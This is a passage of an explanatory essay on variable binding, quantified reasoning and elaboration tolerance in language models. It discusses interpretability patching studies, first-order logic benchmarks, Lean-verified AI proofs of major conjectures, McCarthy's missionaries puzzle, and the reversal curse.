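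These "propositional probes" are less propositional than their name suggests. To cover every statement pairing 100 people with 100 jobs, they need to recognise only the 100 names and the 100 jobs, because they use the same comparison for every pair. A separate detector for each statement would require 10,000 detectors. The probes still require a fixed list of predicates and properties, so they can't read out arbitrary sentences.

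Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The probes still recovered the correct facts in three situations that lead models to give answers unfaithful to the text, including hidden instructions in the prompt and gender bias. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to bind the objects to their properties, because the error can occur later.

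*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts about seven boxes whose contents change. In Llama-3.1-70B, probes could not reliably recover the contents of all the boxes from the vector at the final token. This is evidence against the idea that the model keeps a complete, updated picture of the situation in one vector, and it is consistent with the results on names and jobs, which probes found at separate tokens.

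### Following a chain of assignments

In the lists of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, each item belongs to only one group. A floor plan is harder, because the kitchen may adjoin both the pantry and the hall, and a model has to connect the different sentences that mention it. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied a simple case of this problem using short computer programs. For example, a program might contain these lines among others:

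- b = 8
- q = b
- z = q

To find the value of z, the model has to follow the chain from z to q to b to 8. Each program has 16 assignments and a question, with chains of up to four steps and other chains as distractors. Wu and colleagues trained a small transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 such programs. Its accuracy rose in three phases:

| Phase | Accuracy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
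| Up to step 800 | about 12% | Outputs a digit more or less at random |
| Steps 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Often outputs the number on the first or second line |
| From step 34,000 | over 99.9% by the end | Follows the assignments |

The second strategy works surprisingly often because long chains tend to start near the top of a program.

Wu and colleagues traced the final strategy by changing the 8 in the first assignment to another number and patching the resulting activations into the original run, one location at a time. Patching changed the answer mainly at the tokens on the right-hand side of the relevant lines, in successively later layers. The value thus moves from "8" to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", and finally to the question. One attention head took part in the second and third steps, which suggests the model partly reuses the same operation.

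The model stores a variable's name and its value in different parts of a token's vector. When Wu and colleagues swapped only the part for the value, the answer changed as predicted in 92% of cases, compared with 87% when they swapped the part for the name.

But when the answer is on the first line, the trained model usually still takes the old shortcut of copying that number directly to the end, without following the chain. An accuracy of 99.9% would not have revealed this. Patching also had weaker effects at the later links of three- and four-step chains, so the evidence for the mechanism is strongest for short chains.

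### Heads that represent roles

A variable should also work for values that the model has never seen in that place. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested this with two rules that Marcus and colleagues used in 1999 to study infants. Under ABA, the third item repeats the first, and under ABB, it repeats the second. The items are random tokens, so the model can't rely on associations between particular words. After two examples, Llama-3.1-70B completed 95% of the sequences correctly.

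Yang and colleagues propose that the model does this in three stages:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the items in each example and represent the third item by its role, A or B.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the roles in the examples to predict the role of the missing item.
3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the token that has this role in the new sequence.

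Their patching experiment tests whether the activations represent a word's role or the word itself. Suppose one prompt is "dog cat dog, sun map" and another is "cat dog dog, map sun". The correct next word is "sun" in both, but it has role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. Activations from the second prompt are then copied into the first. If they represent only the word "sun", the answer should stay the same. If they represent role B, it should change to "map". Patching the proposed heads in the early and middle layers shifted the model's output in this direction.

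When Yang and colleagues switched off the most important heads of any of the three types, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off other heads had a comparable effect only after nearly all of them were off. They found the three types in all the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models they tested, but found no robust evidence of abstraction heads in GPT-2 models, which did poorly on the task. The same three stages appeared in analogies between letter strings and between words. But the important heads for word analogies were often different, so the model doesn't seem to have one set of heads that handles roles in every task.

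In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel found that these stages already work before a model has seen enough examples to answer reliably. Copying activations from a prompt with more examples into a one-example prompt raised accuracy from 17% to 88%.

### Varied data, with or without attention

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the rules ABA and ABB. They measured how often patching in the other role changed the answer to the one that the other rule requires. The main influence was the variety of the training data:

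| Training data | Answers changed by patching |
|---|---|
| 50 different tokens, two rules | 0% |
| 100 different tokens, two rules | 5% |
| 100 different tokens, ten rules | 95% |
| 500 or more different tokens, two rules | close to 100% |

Li and Webb took these measurements when each model first reached 95% accuracy. Models with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens also developed the mechanism after much longer training. Li and Webb also trained models on data in which each token occurred only as A or only as B, then tested them with these roles reversed. Models with larger vocabularies passed this test. Models with a vocabulary of 100 failed it, much as Marcus's network failed on odd numbers after training on even ones.

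Most surprisingly, a plain feedforward network, which has no attention and receives all the tokens at once through fixed inputs, also reached 100% in all five runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. A second task is better evidence of binding, because a network could pass the first by storing a single proposition, such as "the example repeats its first item", and fetching the right token from the new sequence. In the second task, the network receives arbitrary tokens arranged like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to output "tall". Patching the labels changed the answer every time in both networks.

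The plain network resembles those McCarthy criticised, so his objection does not hold for every network without attention. But its input has a fixed number of places, so it could not handle a house with more rooms than its designers planned for. Li and Webb reproduced only the abstraction heads, and their small transformers applied the rule differently from large language models. It remains unclear how the plain network applies it.

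### Are these symbols?

Yang and colleagues call the mechanisms symbolic because these have two properties of symbol systems. The representation of a role stays the same whatever token fills it, and the model uses the role as a pointer to a token stored elsewhere. They consider this evidence against both the view that language models are only "stochastic parrots" and the claim that networks need built-in symbol processing. But they think it partly vindicates Fodor and Pylyshyn, since the networks seem to acquire abstract reasoning only by developing symbol processing of their own.

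The main reason for doubt is that the representations aren't fully abstract, since the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads also contain some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues reply that one part of these outputs is abstract, because a classifier trained to recognise the rule with one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on entirely different tokens. They leave open whether the models implement symbolic processes or only approximate them, and point out that people also reason better about some subjects than others. Even the terminology is unsettled, as Wessel's work also exists in a nearly identical version called *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*.

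Others might accept that the mechanisms are symbolic but object that the network merely implements a classical architecture, a reply Wu and colleagues expect from "classicist" critics. This objection is one side of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, and it doesn't support the claim that networks are limited to propositions. In 2005 d'Avila Garcez wanted to be able to see variables and their relationships in a network, and patching now makes this possible for some simple tasks.

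### From binding to quantifiers

A model that binds Alice to France and Bob to Thailand represents a list of particular facts. Such a list contains no quantifiers, even if each fact uses a two-place predicate, as in Loves(Tim, tea).

The rule ABA, in which "x y" continues with x for every x and y, comes closer to a quantified statement. The model applies the rule to arbitrary tokens and represents it largely independently of them. But applying a rule to the next case differs from judging whether a general statement is true. To check that every closet adjoins a bedroom, a model has to keep track of each closet across several facts, find a bedroom that adjoins it, and make sure it has checked every closet.

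Barnden's example is a rule that gives a grant to any town whose communists are all atheists. Applying it takes more than matching properties to objects, because the general statement "all the town's communists are atheists" is itself a condition in another rule. None of these patching experiments looked for a representation of such a statement. They used short lists, assignments and repetition patterns, which never require the model to combine "for every" with "there is".

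## Quantified reasoning by language models: test results and machine-checked proofs

The evidence from language models' written output seems to conflict on whether they can reason with quantifiers. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) found that strong models still made more mistakes as chains of simple rules got longer. But by the end of November, AI models had proved the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP, two famous conjectures in theoretical computer science whose statements contain nested quantifiers.

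### How a first-order reasoning test works

A typical test item gives some premises and a conclusion, and the model has to answer "true", "false" or "unknown". Suppose the premises are:

1. Every closet adjoins a bedroom.
2. Every bedroom has a window.
3. The cloakroom is a closet.

| Conclusion | Answer |
|---|---|
| The cloakroom adjoins a room with a window. | True |
| The cloakroom adjoins no room with a window. | False |
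| There is a bedroom that every closet adjoins. | Unknown |

For the first conclusion, the model has to apply premise 1 to the cloakroom, which gives some bedroom y, and then apply premise 2 to y. The last conclusion reverses the order of the quantifiers in premise 1. It is true if the cloakroom is the only closet, but false if another closet adjoins only a different bedroom, so the premises neither prove nor disprove it.

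Test designers often start with logical formulas and use a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules, to compute the right answer. A template, a person or a language model then turns the formulas into English.

A model that answers "true" to the last question might have made a translation error, misreading premise 1 as saying that a single bedroom adjoins every closet. Or it might have understood the premise and made an inference error, drawing an invalid conclusion from it. The answer alone doesn't show which error the model made.

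### FOLIO, PrOntoQA and syllogisms

Simeng Han and colleagues first released FOLIO, a test of logical reasoning, in 2022. It has 1,430 conclusions based on 487 sets of premises. People wrote the sentences and the matching logical formulas, and a theorem prover checked the answers. GPT-4 scored 64%, about the same as people without training in logic (62%). People who knew first-order logic scored 96%.

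In PrOntoQA, also from 2022, Abulhair Saparov and He He used invented words, as in "every wumpus is a tumpus", so that models could not rely on facts they already knew. The models of the time usually made valid individual steps, but when several valid steps were available, they often chose one that did not lead to the conclusion and did not go back to try another. A 2023 follow-up found that models had trouble with proofs longer than the examples in the prompt, and that they needed to see examples of proof by contradiction before they could use it.

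Syllogisms allow a closer comparison with people, because psychologists have studied them for a century. Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models in Google's PaLM 2 family reasoned more logically than smaller ones, and more logically than people. But even the largest model made some of the same systematic errors as people. In a study by Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues, people and models were more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion was believable.

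Nearly all predicates in syllogisms and PrOntoQA problems are unary, as in "every A is a B". Of these tests, only FOLIO regularly includes relations between objects, which McCarthy found missing from neural networks.

### Translation errors and inference errors

One way to separate the two kinds of error is to let the model translate the problem into logic and have a prover do the inference. Liangming Pan and colleagues tried this in 2023 with a system called Logic-LM. Their results for GPT-4 were:

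| Method | FOLIO | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers directly | 69% | 77% |
| GPT-4 writes out its steps first | 71% | 99% |
| GPT-4 translates and a prover infers | 79% | 83% |

The prover makes no invalid inferences, so nearly all the errors in the last row come from translation, including formulas that the prover could not parse. On FOLIO, replacing written steps with the prover raised the score by 8 percentage points, which suggests that GPT-4 often interpreted the premises correctly but reasoned badly from them. On PrOntoQA, the prover lowered the score by 16 points, because GPT-4 could already do these simple inferences almost perfectly in English and translating them into logic only added mistakes.

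### Longer chains and current models

FOLIO problems need at most seven steps. Zheng and colleagues built a harder test from chains of 5 to 20 steps. A short version with two steps works like this:

1. The program starts with a chain of rules, such as "every closet is small" and "every small room is dark".
2. It widens some rules by adding a condition or an alternative. The second rule might become "every small room is dark or heated".
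3. It combines the rules into one overall rule, that every closet is dark or heated.
4. It uses this rule to produce questions. If r1 is a closet, "r1 is dark or heated" is true, "r1 is neither dark nor heated" is false, and "r1 is dark" is unknown.

The program can also add up to 20 distractors, rules that mention the same properties but don't affect any answer. A language model then writes the problem in English about a chosen topic. To catch mistakes, a model translates the English back into logic, and a prover computes the answer again. If the answer has changed, the program generates a new version. This check can miss mistakes, because a mistranslated problem can have the same answer as the original.

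Zheng and colleagues gave 2,880 of these problems to six reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, and two ordinary language models. Gemini-3.1-Pro was the most accurate, while GPT-5.4-High offered the best balance of accuracy and cost. Accuracy fell with longer chains, wider rules and more distractors in the problems, though distractors affected these two models less. The models did better when the answer was "true" than when it was "false" or "unknown", and many errors came from too little reasoning. To answer "unknown", a model must rule out a derivation in either direction, whereas a single derivation is enough for "true".

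These failures are not evidence that networks are limited to propositions. The test uses only unary predicates, and each rule applies to one object at a time, so Zheng and colleagues omit the quantifier when they write the rules in short form. This leaves propositional logic about a single object, so a system with McCarthy's "unary or even propositional fixation" could get every question right.

More generally, a sentence with only unary predicates needs only a fixed list of propositions. Its k properties can combine in at most 2^k ways, and its truth depends only on which combinations occur (if it doesn't say that two objects are identical or different). The closet sentence has no such list, because its truth also depends on which rooms adjoin.

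The existing tests also don't show how accuracy changes with the number of nested quantifiers. Zheng and colleagues compare seven tests, including their own and the one by Clark and colleagues. The tests vary depth, width, types of rules, distractors and topics, but none has a setting for how deeply the quantifiers are nested or how many objects a predicate relates.

### Changing the names and the wording

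A logical derivation stays valid when its subject matter changes, for example when "wumpus" replaces "closet" throughout. Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models reason equally well across topics by putting identical logical structures into problems about food, animals, universities and mathematics. They found that the models' accuracy varied with the topic.

D'Avila Garcez goes further, writing that "a mere change in naming convention" can dramatically affect a model's reasoning. He cites GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study in which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues altered school arithmetic problems. But changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did, and the dramatic drop, of up to 65%, came from adding a sentence that seemed relevant but wasn't. Also in 2024, Xinyun Chen and colleagues found that reordering the premises of a logic problem could lower accuracy by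 more than 30%.

These are failures of reliability, but the 2024 models are long out of date, and the distractor results suggest that the strongest models have become less sensitive to irrelevant material. The problems also don't test reasoning with quantifiers in isolation. If an irrelevant sentence about apples can mislead a model, the model has a general weakness that affects propositional reasoning too.

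### What Lean checks

Mathematics is full of relations and nested quantifiers, so it tests reasoning that most logic benchmarks leave out. Long proofs are hard to check by hand, but a proof assistant such as Lean can check them automatically. People or AI models state a theorem and write its proof in Lean, which is a programming language. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts the proof only if every step follows.

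Lean's language is stronger than first-order logic, because its quantifiers can range over properties as well as objects. For example, one can write the principle of induction as a single sentence:

∀P ( P(0) ∧ ∀n (P(n) → P(n+1)) → ∀n P(n) )

Under the second-order induction axiom, any property that is true of 0, and true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, is true of every natural number. First-order arithmetic can't quantify over properties, so it needs a separate axiom for each property that a formula can define.

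In Lean, a proof of a "for every" statement is a function that takes any object and returns a proof for that object. A proof of a "there is" statement is an object together with a proof that it has the required property. Suppose the premises h1 and h2 are that every closet adjoins a bedroom and that every bedroom has a window. A model can prove that every closet adjoins a room with a window in three lines:

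```
intro x hx
obtain ⟨y, hb, ha⟩ := h1 x hx
exact ⟨y, h2 y hb, ha⟩
```

1. The first line introduces an arbitrary room x and the assumption hx that x is a closet. Because the proof assumes nothing else about x, its result will hold for every closet.
2. The second line applies h1 to x, which gives a room y and two facts: y is a bedroom (hb), and x adjoins y (ha).
3. The last line offers y as the room that the theorem says exists. It applies h2 to y to show that y has a window, and uses ha to show that x adjoins it.

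The model has to get the quantifiers in the right order. To prove from these premises that every closet adjoins the same bedroom, it would have to name the bedroom before introducing a closet. But h1 yields a bedroom only when applied to a closet, so Lean would reject the attempt.

Here x and y are explicit variables, and the proof works for a house of any size, even an infinite one. A model that writes such proofs does more than list facts about particular rooms.

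### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean catches errors of inference, but it can't tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

The statement is false, although it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. When a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the weaker statement.

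Quanta Magazine describes the usual safeguards for Lean proofs in *Transformation*, its weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. Reviewers first compile the proof so that Lean checks it. They then repeat this with independent versions of Lean, in case the proof passed only because of a bug in one of them, and run a program called a comparator to check that the proof doesn't redefine any key concepts.

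Models have also become good at translating mathematics. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model turned a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, following a 1995 account of the argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. The Lean proof is about 13 million lines long. People had already found this proof, so it is evidence of translation rather than discovery, but it is still far beyond the abilities of GPT-4, which had difficulty with sentences about wumpuses.

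### From AlphaProof to the Unique Games Conjecture

Thomas Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind described AlphaProof in *Nature* in November 2025. A transformer proposes the next line of a Lean proof and estimates how hard the rest will be. A search program explores the most promising lines, and Lean runs each one and returns whatever remains to be proved. The system learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for proofs that Lean accepted. It trained on about 80 million statements, which another model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language.

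AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Together with a geometry system that solved a fourth, it scored high enough for a silver medal. People translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days. Aaronson reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that in May 2026 a later system, AlphaProof Nexus, settled nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with complete proofs in Lean.

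On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger collection of results, among them a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each item needs one of k colours. Each rule links two items, and the colour of one determines the colour that the other must have. The conjecture states that for every ε > 0, there is a number of colours k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where one can satisfy at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from those where one can satisfy at most a fraction ε. (A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.)

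The term "NP-hard" involves further quantifiers. Proving NP-hardness means giving an efficient procedure that converts every instance of a known hard problem into a puzzle of the right kind. The model therefore had to construct this procedure, just as the three-line proof had to supply y. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof comes with a Lean certificate. The model did more than assemble known constructions. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

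Separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP from Anthropic and OpenAI followed on 23 November. The theorem concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant without the minus signs. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast methods for computing the determinant, but the theorem states that for every polynomial p, there is a size n such that no circuit with at most p(n) additions and multiplications computes the permanent of n × n matrices. The statement therefore alternates between "for every" and "there is", since "no circuit computes the permanent" means that every circuit fails to compute it.

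*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that Anthropic's model proved that a circuit needs at least exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c > 0. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than every polynomial, because n^k equals exp(k·log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k·log n however large k is. Both proofs end with diagonalisation, which constructs an object that differs from every object on a list in at least one place, and so again combines "for every" with "there is".

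Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP has about 73,000 lines in Lean and OpenAI's has 440,000, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Anthropic's model, Claude, also wrote the paper and translated its proof into Lean itself. People had done the translation for AlphaProof at the Olympiad. Days before the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Anthropic models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the Lean code for that proof at 17.4 million lines.

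### Why test scores and proofs seem to disagree

A test measures how often a model is right, usually on its first attempt, while a published proof shows that it succeeded at least once. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000. It would score 0.1% on a test that allows one attempt per question. If Lean checks every attempt, users can ignore the failures, and 3,000 attempts give the model a 95% chance of producing a correct proof.

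The amount of reasoning also differs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each of its October results took, on average, computation equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, while many errors in the test by Zheng and colleagues came from too little reasoning. Unreleased models also produced most of the famous proofs, whereas Zheng and colleagues tested models that were publicly available in the first half of the year.

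The test results and the proofs are therefore compatible. The proofs show that language models can construct arguments with nested quantifiers, though this doesn't guarantee that a model will answer the next question about a closet correctly. Models make mistakes on long problems, but the test scores don't show that any particular kind of logic is beyond them.

### Who deserves the credit when a checker is used?

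D'Avila Garcez could accept all these proofs and still deny that they count in favour of neural networks. He classes a language model as a "neurosymbolic hybrid system" when its output goes to a proof assistant or when it writes a computer program. In his view, the network itself remains "grounded on the data", and its symbolic output makes symbol manipulation possible. On this account, Lean supplies the first-order reasoning that the network lacks.

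"Hybrid" is a fair description of AlphaProof. The search program and Lean are both conventional software, and Lean's results also shaped the network's weights during training. Besides accepting or rejecting proofs, Lean reports what remains to be proved and has commands that search for short proofs. One of these commands could probably prove the theorem about closets and windows without the model naming y.

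But this doesn't explain the long proofs. Lean checks whether a step is valid, not whether it is useful. At any point in a proof, there are endless valid steps that don't help complete it, such as proving again that every bedroom has a window. If each of 73,000 lines offered only two valid steps, one useful and one useless, a system that chose at random would find the proof with a probability of one in 2^73,000. In these systems, the network makes most of the choices about which objects to introduce, which general statements to apply to them and which lemmas to prove first.

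Krdzavac and Engel's *Neurosymbolic Inference, Reasoning and Proving in Propositional Logic* defines inference as applying a rule that preserves truth, and reasoning as also including decisions about how to search and in what order to apply the rules. It calls what networks do "pattern-based inference" because they don't use explicit rules. But a model that writes a Lean proof does output explicit rules, in an order it has chosen. Although Krdzavac and Engel use the distinction for a different purpose, by their definitions the model does much of the reasoning and Lean confirms the inferences.

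The model can also be compared with a mathematician who uses Lean. Using a checker doesn't show that the mathematician can't reason with quantifiers. The checker makes the result more trustworthy, but the mathematician still supplies the argument.

McCarthy's critique is about the network itself, and when a network is used with Lean, the network writes the variables, the quantifiers and the objects that satisfy them. "Neurosymbolic" may still be the right label for the combined system.

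### Proofs without a checker

The network's contribution is easier to see in proofs written in ordinary language, because no formal checker screens them before people read them. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access to the result. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics".

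In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had looked for decades for a method this fast that made no random choices. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, the three write that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified and simplified the argument. A correct method must find a minimum spanning tree in every possible network, so the argument can't consist of a list of cases.

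OpenAI's October release includes many more examples, in 722 papers by Xena's count, about 45% of them with some Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. By 12 November, three of the papers without Lean code had been retracted because of a sign error. Lean would have caught that error, but it was a slip in calculation rather than a confusion about quantifiers. Mathematicians had only begun to work through the papers, so more of them may have errors.

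D'Avila Garcez can't easily count these proofs as neurosymbolic, because his own definition requires more than symbolic input and output. He could still point out that a model might have run programs or used Lean while looking for a proof, and OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether the model did.

His other objection is that errors inevitably accumulate in a chain of thought. If each step is right with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, a 20-step chain is right 82% of the time and a 100-step chain only 37% of the time. This fits the fall in accuracy on longer test problems. But at that rate, a 1,000-step proof would be right about once in 23,000 attempts. Models that write correct proofs this long must either make far fewer errors per step or find and correct their errors before they finish.

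## Whether a network can use a new fact as soon as it is told

Elaboration tolerance, the half of McCarthy's critique that later writers mostly left out, concerns how easily a system can take in changes to the facts. Such changes happen in everyday life but not within a proof, whose axioms stay the same throughout.

### A puzzle and its elaborations

McCarthy kept working on the idea after the commentary. In February 1988 he made a first systematic attempt in *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 1988). In a June draft (McCarthy, 1988), he imagined a travel agent who hears that a summit meeting is about to start in Moscow and therefore sends a traveller through another city. A route planner that stores only fares and timetables cannot represent this fact.

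The fullest account is McCarthy (2003), *Elaboration Tolerance*, a paper he presented in 1998 and later revised. It uses a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the missionaries are ever outnumbered on either bank, the cannibals will eat them.

The usual program describes each situation by the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the first bank. The puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000. There are only 32 combinations, so a short program can find the solution, which takes 11 crossings. But these three numbers can't record where the oars are or which missionary can row. The program has the same weakness as the room network's fixed list of descriptors, although it isn't a neural network. McCarthy also wrote this description out in logic and set theory, and noted that it still had very little elaboration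 tolerance.

He listed about 20 elaborations, including these:

| Added sentence | Effect on the puzzle |
|---|---|
| The missionaries can't row. | It becomes impossible, because every solution puts two missionaries in the boat at some point. |
| Only one missionary and one cannibal can row. | It is still solvable, but the solver now has to distinguish individuals. |
| There is an oar on each bank. | One person can row across with a single oar to fetch the other. |
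| There is a bridge. | If two people can use it at once, any number can cross. |
| The boat leaks. | Somebody has to bail while somebody else rows. |

People understand each change from the sentence alone. By McCarthy's standard, a program should also accept changes as "sentences added to the statement of the problem", without requiring edits to what is already there.

Logic can sometimes meet this standard. Suppose a rule states that a group that crosses the river ends up on the other bank unless the crossing is abnormal. To account for missionaries who cannot row, one leaves this rule unchanged and adds two sentences, one stating that no missionary can row and the other that a crossing is abnormal if nobody in the group can row. This requires nonmonotonic reasoning, which draws conclusions by default, such as that the boat is usable, and can withdraw them when new information arrives.

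Other changes are harder. If the program already has the sentence that there are three missionaries, adding that there are four produces a contradiction, so somebody has to find and replace certain 3s. McCarthy called this "minor brain surgery". He admitted that he didn't know how to write a formalism that would tolerate even most of his elaborations, so logic had not met his standard either. Accepting a change is also different from working out its consequences. McCarthy originally wrote that if the boat holds three, four missionaries and four cannibals can cross but five of each can't, but Joohyung Lee later showed that five of each can.

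### The familiar answer to an altered question

McCarthy wanted a formalism as tolerant as English combined with human background knowledge. A language model takes English as its input and has learned a lot about rivers and boats, so adding "the missionaries can't row" to its prompt requires no new input units or weights, though the model may not use the sentence correctly.

Ishay and Lee (2025), in *LLM+AL*, tested four models from 2024 on the original puzzle and 16 of the elaborations. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved none of the 17, GPT-4 solved three, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved seven by their count. In the version where the missionaries can't row, the first three models all produced plans in which a missionary rows. o1-preview made a different kind of mistake, declaring five solvable versions impossible.

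Ishay and Lee also let GPT-4 write Python programs to search for a plan. GPT-4 reused its code for the original puzzle on five elaborations that needed different code, including the bridge, the leaking boat and the missionaries who can't row. In another version, one missionary can walk on water. GPT-4's program returned the standard plan of 11 crossings, which still works, but seven crossings are enough.

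It worked better to have o1-preview translate each puzzle into a logical language for describing actions and have a conventional solver search for the plan. This method solved seven versions automatically. For each of the other ten, people had to make about three corrections to the translated program. By contrast, 50 rounds of corrections in English did not help GPT-4.

These models are long out of date, but newer ones also tend to give the original answer to an altered question. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 variants of them. The models solved the originals almost perfectly but did worse than people on the variants. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used "unpuzzles", familiar puzzles altered so that the answer is obvious. Even models that reasoned at length gave the solution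 to the original about a fifth of the time. When the same easy problems appeared in a different setting, some models scored higher than on the original puzzles. The models could therefore do the reasoning, but recognising the puzzle misled them.

The clearest comparison with people comes from Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*. In one of their riddles, a cowboy arrives on Friday, spends three days in town and also leaves on Friday. The trick is that Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick, and the answer is simply that Monday comes three days after Friday. They gave 30 such pairs to 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

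| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

To measure memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. However, they ran all the models without extended reasoning and asked for a one-sentence explanation, which left little room to revise a first answer. Results also varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the large majority of the altered riddles literally, while each of the others treated more than a third of them as trick questions.

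Models can also make mistakes with altered texts when the task is to work out the rules of a language. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tested three frontier models on altered versions of 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver infers how an unfamiliar language works from translated examples. Some of the models' answers contradicted the altered examples. The models may have memorised the published solutions or fallen back on patterns from widely used languages, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

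### A fact in the prompt

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes in general terms two ways a language model can take in a fact. If the fact is in the prompt, the model computes keys and values from it and stores them as a temporary memory that attention uses, while its weights stay the same. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new text, writes the fact into the weights.

The first route gives one answer to McCarthy's question about Q and X, since a model can apply the rule for Chinese names in its next sentence after somebody types it into the prompt. McCarthy was right that this doesn't require thousands of connections to change at once. But current models were trained on a great deal of text about Chinese spelling, so a fair test would have to use invented pronunciation rules.

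Smolensky expected a separate rule interpreter to handle such instructions while the network for ordinary pronunciation kept working as before. A rule given in a prompt can likewise override a habit without erasing it. But in a transformer, the same weights process the rule and produce the habitual answer. The ability to follow a stated rule came from training on ordinary text, without anyone building in an interpreter.

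Smolensky predicted that readers would often misapply new rules for letters that are easy to pronounce in English. Models make similar mistakes when an altered riddle closely resembles one they have memorised. If the analogy holds, new rules for Q and X are an easy test, and a rule that T is pronounced like D would be a harder one.

The main disadvantage of putting a rule in the prompt is that the model can use it only while it stays there. A person who learns about Q today can use the rule next week, whereas a model starts its next conversation without it. Software can save the rule and insert it into every later prompt, but this becomes difficult when there are many facts. In an experiment described below, researchers gave a model only an eighth of the documents in their largest collections, partly because longer prompts caused interference.

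### The reversal curse

Fine-tuning makes a fact permanent, but the model may then be able to use it only in the form in which it learned it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For some celebrities the name always came first, and for others the description did. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. They then asked about the facts in both directions:

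| Order in training | Same direction | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the name had come first in training, the description did not make the correct name more likely than a random one. Larger models, more data and extra examples of other facts in both orders did not help. But when the statement was in the prompt, GPT-3 reversed it correctly 100% of the time, and the smallest version, with 350 million parameters, scored at least 96%.

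Berglund and colleagues suggest an explanation. Training on "A is B" adjusts the weights so that the model predicts B after A. This may add information about B to the model's representation of A, but it doesn't train the model to predict A after B. A logical database, by contrast, can retrieve the same stored fact from either A or B.

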